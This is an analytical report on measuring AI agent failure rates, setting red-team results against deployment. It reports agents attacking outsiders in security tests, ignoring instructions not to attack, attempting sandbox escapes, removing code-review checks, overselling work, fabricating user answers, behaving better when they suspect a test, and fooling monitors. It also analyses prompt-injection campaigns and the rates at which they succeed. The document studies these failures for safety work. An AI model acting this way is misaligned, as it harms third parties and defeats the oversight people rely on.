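If a model behaves better when it suspects an alignment test, the test understates its failure rate in use. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, several of which represented fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more. This is consistent with its good behavior depending partly on noticing the test, although suppressing a feature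 may also change other things.

The same doubt applies to recent improvements in agents. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. To find out how common this behavior is, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

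| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without a failure, which would at best put its failure rate below 1% in tests like these. Those runs don't limit how often it might fail in a similar situation that it believes is real.

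GPT-5.5's zero is also doubtful because, when the model didn't go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

### Tests that make an agent look too dangerous

A model may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated and that its actions therefore can't hurt anyone. If it then acts more recklessly than it would in reality, the test overstates the failure rate. AISI calls this belief simulation awareness and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness, which here means recognizing a test of alignment.

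In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a simulated replication of several security incidents, including its own and AISI's. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it also stated that it believed something was fake. Mythos 5 stated that the whole environment was fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

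These models might not have behaved better in a real environment, because a stated belief may be an excuse for an action rather than its cause. In Anthropic's real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation when it was on the open internet. When researchers reran the session with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

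Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar when they restarted AISI's incident in a simulator. They added up to 16 clarifications to the notes that Mythos 5 read on resuming, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four clarifications or more, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

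Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking its target was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated a 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted this. When Anthropic reran the key moment, the model acted against the company in 69% of runs. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Correcting Opus 4.7's test results for belief in a simulation would therefore miss the belief that drives its behavior, which is that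 it has permission.

### Should evaluators discount harm in a simulation?

Whether behavior in tests matches behavior in use is hardest to judge for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs in AISI's challenges that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) think that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have driven some of its harmful behavior, but they still find that behavior concerning.

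Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, because a model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. In the real incidents, models made that claim and were wrong. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. An agent that does harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes be mistaken and do real harm. Even if everything was simulated, Astra's attacks went beyond the scope of its task.

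This is a good argument for taking the behavior seriously, but it doesn't let us convert the test rate into a deployment rate. Suppose an agent does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation, and then in 30% of sessions. If it believes this in 89% of test runs, its test failure rate is 27%. If it believes this in 0.76% of real sessions, its deployment failure rate is 0.23%, about 117 times lower.

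A developer can't simply divide by 117, though, because the 0.76% is an average over ordinary internal work. The belief may be much more common in the sessions where an agent can do the most damage. Mythos 5 formed it in a session of that kind, on the real internet during a hard security exercise.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version of Claude Code and checked it against real sessions. A model summarized the tasks from AISI staff's use of Claude Code, and the researchers ran those tasks again in the simulator. Three Claude models then picked the transcript more likely to be a test from each pair. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

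On tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all three could still tell the difference. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes, which were unlike anything in the ordinary sessions. The simulator had removed most of the suspicion caused by the environment, but the task itself still caused suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports the same pattern for open-weight models in agentic misalignment scenarios, where awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario looked.

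If a task makes an agent suspect it is being tested as often in real use as in tests, the suspicion does not distort the measured failure rate, because the agent behaves the same way in both settings. But a developer can only check this for tasks that already occur in use, and many red-team scenarios involve tasks that rarely do.

The case study can't show whether more realistic tests bring measured failure rates closer to real ones, because human reviewers found no sabotage by any of the four models tested, including GPT-5. It does give one hint that behavior in tests carries over to real use. In the simulations, Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it considered inappropriate. It also refused twice during AISI's real work, once when a researcher wanted help formatting the descriptions of the test scenarios.

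Newer models are harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked with Petri, the tool Lynch and colleagues used for the sabotage scenario. They had Petri's simulating model draft several versions of each move, improve them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continue with the version that looked most like real use. To measure the result, they showed another copy of the tested model a test transcript and a real one and asked which looked more like real use. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

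| Tested model | Test ranked as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models also mentioned testing less often. In coding tests, the researchers ran the agent inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code or Codex, and this helped further when combined with the first method. A large gap remained even when they started from the first message of real coding sessions, so that the task was the same. In those tests, the best single method stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In AISI's similar comparison, the best detector result was 62% correct, which corresponds to 38% on this scale. The two studies used different simulators and prompts, but the comparison suggests that a simulator can stop being convincing within a few model generations.

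Making the tests more realistic raised scores for concerning behavior in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and lowered them in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work by Lindner and colleagues in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage by Gemini agents to nearly zero.

These shifts don't isolate the effect of awareness, because the realistic tests also differed in content. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehavior in the original tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. That combination never occurred in the realistic versions. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatantly harmful requests in the original tests but went along with harm hidden in routine work in the realistic ones. A developer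 who makes a scenario more realistic must therefore also re-estimate its exposure.

Making tests more realistic also takes computing power that could be used to search for failures. When the researchers instead used a similar amount to let the simulating model try more approaches, they found more concerning behavior, but in less realistic transcripts. A red team that only wants to find failures may prefer this, while one that wants to estimate a failure rate has more reason to use the computing power for realism.

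### Why there is no fixed correction

Suppose two versions of an agent always recognize real use as real, and both fail in 2% of the cases they believe are real. The first suspects an alignment test in half of its test runs and never fails in those, so its test failure rate is 1%. The second believes that a fifth of its test runs are harmless simulations and fails in 30% of those, so its test failure rate is 7.6%. To get the real-world failure rate of 2%, the developer would have to multiply the first rate by 2 and the second by about 0.26.

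The purpose a model attributes to a test can affect its behavior as much as whether it notices the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the chat model Qwen3-32B answered requests from a safety test set. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Abdelnabi and Salem's *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* likewise describes reasoning models that may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A count of how often a model mentions testing combines cases where awareness of a test raises compliance with cases where it lowers it.

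Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can bias the measured failure rate. Suppose half of the scenarios are blatant, with a true failure rate of 40%, and the model notices that 90% of them are tests. The other half are subtle, with a true failure rate of 2%, and it notices 10%. The remaining runs are mostly subtle, so their failure rate is 5.8%, although the true average is 21%. The developer could correct this by calculating the failure rate for each kind of scenario and averaging the two, but only if enough blatant runs remain and the model mentions every test it notices.

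A correction that works for one test may rank two models in the wrong order in another setting. In AISI's challenges, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both results may be right, because the tasks were very different and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. But multiplying both of AISI's rates by the same number would wrongly predict that Astra gets more serious flags than Sol on the coding tasks.

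To measure the right correction for one agent in one situation, a developer would have to observe that agent in the same situation in real use. That observation would already give the failure rate the correction was meant to estimate.

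## What rate can be estimated when an attacker chooses the inputs?

A developer can estimate how often a specified kind of attacker will succeed, but not a lasting rate for attacks in general, because attackers change their methods when their current ones stop working.

For agents, the main threat of this kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user or operator. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may plant the instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for somebody else (indirect injection). The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

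### How attackers differ from ordinary users

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the security firm Gray Swan invited people to hijack agents. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing how the agent responded, submitted only 67,634 of them for scoring. One participant found a template that, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

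Attackers also reuse templates outside competitions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 15,387 injected instructions on the web, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and suspects organized tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

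Some attackers study their target first. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents in text that GitHub hides from human readers. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. One attacker posted the same request twice, disguising it the second time to get past filters.

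Because attacks are rare, one person can change the overall rate. Nakibly and Babo counted 15 attacks among new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and four in September. A single account posted 11 of the June attacks on one day, and without those the two months would have had the same count.

### Attempts per target

With attackers, the exposure identity needs a term for how hard they try:

expected number of compromised agents = number of agents × share that attackers target × S(k)

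Here S(k) is the chance that at least one of k attempts on the same agent succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and attackers target one in 1,000 of them, or 100 agents. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, attackers who make one attempt per target will, on average, compromise one agent. If they make 100 attempts per target, S(100) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the average rises to 63 agents.

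This calculation assumes that all the agents are equally vulnerable. The table shows S(k) for three groups of agents, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every agent | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% for one agent in 10, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 50% for one agent in 50, zero for the rest | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

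A test with one attempt per agent gives the same result for all three groups, but attackers who try 100 times would compromise about 30 times as many agents in the first group as in the third. For a given average, differences between agents always lower S(k) when k is above 1, because attackers waste many attempts on agents they have already compromised or never will compromise. But attackers who use each response to improve their next attempt can succeed faster than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure S(k) for several values of k instead of calculating it from a single attempt.

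### Measured success after repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues studied repeated attempts on chat models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Anthropic now publishes attack success rates against agents by number of attempts. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with more attempts.

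The next table compares some of the published figures with the values the formula would give for equally vulnerable targets. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from TechFeed.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
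| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Every measured figure is below the formula's, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The Opus 4.5 results are consistent with 37% of the scenarios being unbreakable and each attempt on the others having a 7.5% chance of success. Those values give overall success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

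But the same three numbers fit just as well if each attempt on the resistant 37% of scenarios succeeds once in 100,000 tries. An attacker who could make 100,000 attempts would break 86% of all scenarios instead of 63%. Tests with 100 attempts can't distinguish the two cases, and using them to predict much longer campaigns raises the problems of tail extrapolation.

The setting an agent works in can affect the attack success rate more than the number of attempts does. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

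Newer models resist known attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the 3/n bound, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Gray Swan's older benchmark is no longer a useful test of Claude models because it became too easy for them. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview in that benchmark had a success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and close to zero with 100.

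However, these benchmarks use fixed sets of old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks beat defenses whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

### Three percent and nearly 100% from one competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition, which Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents were built on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Some people attacked as users, while others planted instructions in data that the agent would read. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Yet when the researchers built a benchmark from these attacks, the success rate on it reached nearly 100%.

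The first figure counts attempts, including clumsy and exploratory ones. The second counts scenarios in which at least one of many selected attacks worked. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each combination of model and scenario would have received about 1,860 attempts and 64 successes. Even a combination ten times as resistant as the average would then have had a 99.8% chance of breaking at least once. In the competition, attackers broke all 22 models in every scenario.

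The benchmark in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* consists of 4,700 strong attacks selected from those that had already worked, up to five for each combination of model and scenario. A single query was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. Selecting successful attacks doesn't fully explain these rates, because the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

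The 3.4% rate applies to a typical attempt by a mixed crowd, while the benchmark tests what happens when attackers start with that crowd's best attacks. Other agent tests also start with selected attacks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized attacks in advance and found success rates from about 25% to 60% across agents.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The formula would predict about 30 broken scenarios if all were equally vulnerable and attempts were spread evenly across them.

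Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not real-world attack frequencies, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which few real attackers can do. But the rates average over people of very different skill, so a skilled attacker with a widely effective template could succeed more often than the average participant.

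### How common real attacks are

Researchers have started to count injections outside competitions. Their results differ by a factor of more than 30,000, partly because they count different things.

| Where | What the researchers counted | Found | Examined | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hidden attacks on other people's agents | 43 | 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments | 0.3 |
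| Public web | Pages with any injected instruction | 9,676 | 1.2 billion pages | 8 |
| Job applications | Resumes with hidden instructions | 2,030 | 196,682 resumes | 10,300 |

The last row comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), which reports its figure as a lower bound. The rate is probably so high because applicants have an obvious motive and a good idea of what software will read their resumes.

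Most injected instructions on the web aren't meant to steal anything. Many tell AI systems to produce nonsense or not to reuse the page's content, and only 13 of the 15,387 in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection are meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. An agent that reads 50 random pages per session would encounter an injected instruction in about one session in 2,500, and an attempt to extract information in about one in 3 million. But real agents don't choose pages at random. The 9,676 pages with injected instructions sit on just 285 hosts, and a search for known phrases misses disguised instructions and pages that show them only to AI agents.

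These instructions are also weaker than competition attacks. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages that contained them. Closed commercial models followed the instructions in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. Each trial was a single request to a model, not a test of a complete agent.

On GitHub, an average of one item in 3.3 million is an attack, but the rate varies widely between projects. Nineteen of the 43 attacks hit projects of six large technology companies. The most targeted project, Google's Gemini CLI, received four within about 7,300 consecutively numbered items, or roughly one in 2,000. An agent that sorts issues for that project therefore encounters attacks at more than a thousand times the average rate.

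There are no comparable public figures for email or agent traffic, and automated alarms are a poor way to count attacks. Microsoft (2026) saw a sharp, three-month rise in emails that matched a signature for hidden prompt injections, but these were ordinary phishing emails that used the same trick to fool spam filters. In the GitHub study, a language model labeled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them and found 11 more that the model had labeled as something else.

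Even an accurate count can go out of date quickly. Google found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, although most were unsophisticated. At that pace, the number would triple in a year.

### Worst-case claims

Many security specialists would rather know what an attacker can't do, even with unlimited attempts, than rely on a rate. For example, an agent with no access to a company's passwords can't leak them, whatever instructions it reads.

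Such claims are useful because nobody knows how to make a model ignore every injection. Google writes that this isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on." *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives a reason. It tested two detection programs on pairs of emails written to differ in one clause, with one version claiming an authorization that the user had never given. The programs did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart, because the danger depended on what the user had allowed, not on the email's wording. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling their actions.

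Such limits can disrupt legitimate work. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing hidden comments before the models read the text stopped every attack, but it would also remove the hidden notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. The researchers found 35 times as many of these notes as attacks.

A worst-case test may also fail to distinguish between products. In the 2025 competition, attackers broke all 22 models in every scenario, so a company couldn't use that measure to choose between them, even though attack success rates per attempt differed considerably across models.

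### Expected losses

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent, or an insurer setting a premium, still needs to know how much attacks are likely to cost. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should specify how many malicious users they assume, what resources those users have and whether they can keep trying. They also note that developers can ban attackers and fix weaknesses, so a realistic attacker doesn't have unlimited attempts.

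Such assumptions give a range of estimates. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 GitHub issues a year, with success rates from the Opus 5 benchmark for a strong model and from the GitHub replay for a small one.

| Assumption | Attackers per year | Success per attacker | Expected successful attackers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average project, strong model, one attempt each | 0.003 | 0.2% | 0.000006 |
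| Heavily targeted project, strong model, one attempt each | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Heavily targeted project, strong model, 15 attempts each | 5 | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| Heavily targeted project, small model, one attempt each | 5 | 19% | 0.95 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but a company that knows its project and its model can rule out most of that range. If it runs a heavily targeted project with the strong model, and a successful attack costs $200,000, it should expect to lose between $2,000 and $20,000 a year. This estimate depends on the benchmark attacks resembling those the agent will face and on the number of attackers staying the same. If ten times as many people attack, the expected loss is ten times as high.

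An insurer also has to consider how many customers could suffer losses at once. In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models, depending on the model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a loss each year, for an average of ten losses a year. If the companies' risks are independent, the number will usually be close to ten. If they all use the same model and one attack template can defeat it, the insurer may see no losses for 99 years and 1,000 in the next.

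## How often do agents fail in real use, and how does that compare with red-team results?

Researchers now have a few failure rates from real use of coding agents. In one set of public sessions, agents seriously weakened the review of their own work about 2% of the time. In a test modeled on real incidents, three Claude models took severely harmful actions in 31% to 82% of runs. The two rates measure different behavior in different units, so their ratio is not a conversion factor.

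### Overselling and monitor evasion in 8,600 sessions

The 2% comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research lab Transluce of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The sessions were ordinary work, so there was no test for the agents to recognize.

Transluce looked for two kinds of failure, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it tells the user that work is more complete or better verified than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a failing test or skipping a required code review. Transluce called a case severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

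In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required an approving review before merging code into its main branch. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own code, and restored the requirement. The code deployed automatically. In a severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled.

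Claude Opus 5 graded each session against a written rubric. Claude Fable had drafted the rubrics, and the researchers revised them after checking severe flags among 100 random sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then rechecked every severe case by writing the best argument that the behavior was absent and deciding whether to overturn the verdict.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
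| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The totals are high partly because the rubrics are strict. A misleading claim counts as a failure even if the agent corrects it three turns later, and so does a skipped check even if the agent tells the user about it.

### Why the two groups of sessions differ

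Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have contained about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion. They contained at most one, since two would round to 0.1%.

The users were certainly different. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the *SWE-chat* sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and they warn that these early adopters may not represent other users. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers who leave all the writing to an agent may also supervise it less.

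The evasion rate also depends on how often agents encounter a check they could evade. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules, which the agents repeatedly broke. Without those 41 cases, but with all of that user's sessions still counted, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. Transluce does not report how many sessions in each group had a check to evade. Its own agents may have been less willing to evade checks, or they may have encountered fewer.

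The models may have differed. Claude Opus 4.6 handled nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce graded for monitor evasion. Some users may also have accepted the behavior without saying so. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a branch, and the user just asked for more changes.

SWE-chat may also be missing some of the worst sessions, because its logs are linked to saved code and a user who gives up on an agent may save nothing. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

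Whatever the causes, the rate of severe monitor evasion is more than ten times as high in one group as in the other. As with the lawyer and the administrator, no single multiplier could convert a red-team failure rate into both groups' rates.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it correctly passes. Solving Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the true rate gives

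true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. These values are only illustrative. An observed rate of 1.9% then becomes

(0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.79 ≈ 1.1%

About half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. A small change in specificity changes the answer a lot.

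| Specificity | True rate if the observed rate is 1.9% and sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|
| 98.1% | 0% |
| 98.5% | 0.5% |
| 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% |

When failure rates are high, sensitivity matters more than specificity. An observed red-team failure rate of 55%, for example, becomes 68% after correction whether specificity is 98% or 99%, because false alarms are a small part of the total.

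Transluce's own sessions suggest that specificity is higher than 99%, at least for sessions like those. A specificity of 99% would have produced about 37 false severe flags for monitor evasion in 3,671 sessions, but there was at most one flag of any kind.

The grader's specificity could still be lower on SWE-chat. A grader is more likely to mistake a minor failure for a severe one than to see a severe failure in a clean session. SWE-chat had about 640 minor cases of monitor evasion, compared with about 26 in Transluce's sessions. If the grader rated 5% of minor cases as severe, it would add about 32 false severe flags to SWE-chat and about one to Transluce's sessions, which would make the gap between the groups look larger than it is.

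Severity is hard to judge, even for people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find and label failures in 20,574 real coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. When two experts rated the damage in a sample of 100 failures, they initially agreed 71% of the time. The model's rating matched the experts' final agreed rating 64% of the time.

Measuring specificity directly takes a lot of reading, because reviewers have to check many harmless sessions to find a few false alarms. It is easier to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, since reviewers need to read only flagged sessions. The correction then becomes

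true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity

Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to flag failures, and it discarded 46% of its 29,896 initial flags on a second pass. In some of the discarded cases, the model had flagged something that hadn't bothered the developer. Counting the initial flags would have given almost twice as many failures. Experts then checked 200 of the remaining failures, which gave an estimated precision of 93%.

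Sensitivity is harder to measure. With the illustrative values above, the grader would miss about 11 severe cases in SWE-chat, and a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 430 sessions the grader had cleared to find one of them.

A second check can also discard real failures. gu-log (2026), a blog, reports Anthropic's tests of the classifier that reviews an agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Adding a second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

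Even a 0.4% false-positive rate is far too high for counting rare failures. If one tool call in 10,000 is harmful, then in every million calls this classifier would flag about 83 harmful ones and 4,000 harmless ones.

### Seven runs in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched for cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth because it did not include a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four. These incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one evaluation.

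Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. All seven were tests, so this rate, like the one from the smaller scan, is not a deployment failure rate. Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards that its released models have.

A better estimate of how readily the models attack would divide the number of attacks by the number of runs in which a model was stuck on a hacking task and could reach an outside system. If Opus 4.7 had run the evaluation ten times under those conditions, its four attacks would give a rate of 40%, which dividing by 481 million would hide.

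The numerator is uncertain too. The wide scan found all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%, at which the scan would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Some dangerous cases are also especially hard for a grader to recognize. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

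### Rates in the simulated replication

To replicate the incidents in simulation, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware or breaking into a third party's system. In separate tests on ordinary coding work, it counted attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment an agent is supposed to stay in.

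| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking results come from 150 runs. If that means 150 runs per model, the Wilson intervals are about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models are clearly safer than Mythos 5 in this exercise, but the small difference between those two could easily be chance.

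Anthropic thinks these red-team failure rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the model that ran each simulation was actively trying to make the tested model misbehave. Anthropic also says it doesn't know how often the triggering conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorization, arise in deployment. Without that frequency (the exposure), the 82% can't be converted into a deployment failure rate.

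The 82% and the one in 69 million can both be correct. Mythos 5 accounts for one of the seven incident runs. If it behaved in real runs as it did in the replication, we would expect about one attack from one or two encounters with those conditions. The one in 69 million rate is so low mostly because such conditions rarely arose in the scanned transcripts.

Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox tests give some reason to doubt this, because Mythos 5 tried to escape in more than half of the runs even though the tests involved software engineering, data work and running servers.

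### Failures that the audits missed

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that its models would behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. A forecast based on those tests would have omitted this situation and underestimated the deployment failure rate, so red-teaming can understate risk as well as overstate it.

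The same problem occurred with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on its system card, testing before internal deployment found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, when employees used the model under monitoring.

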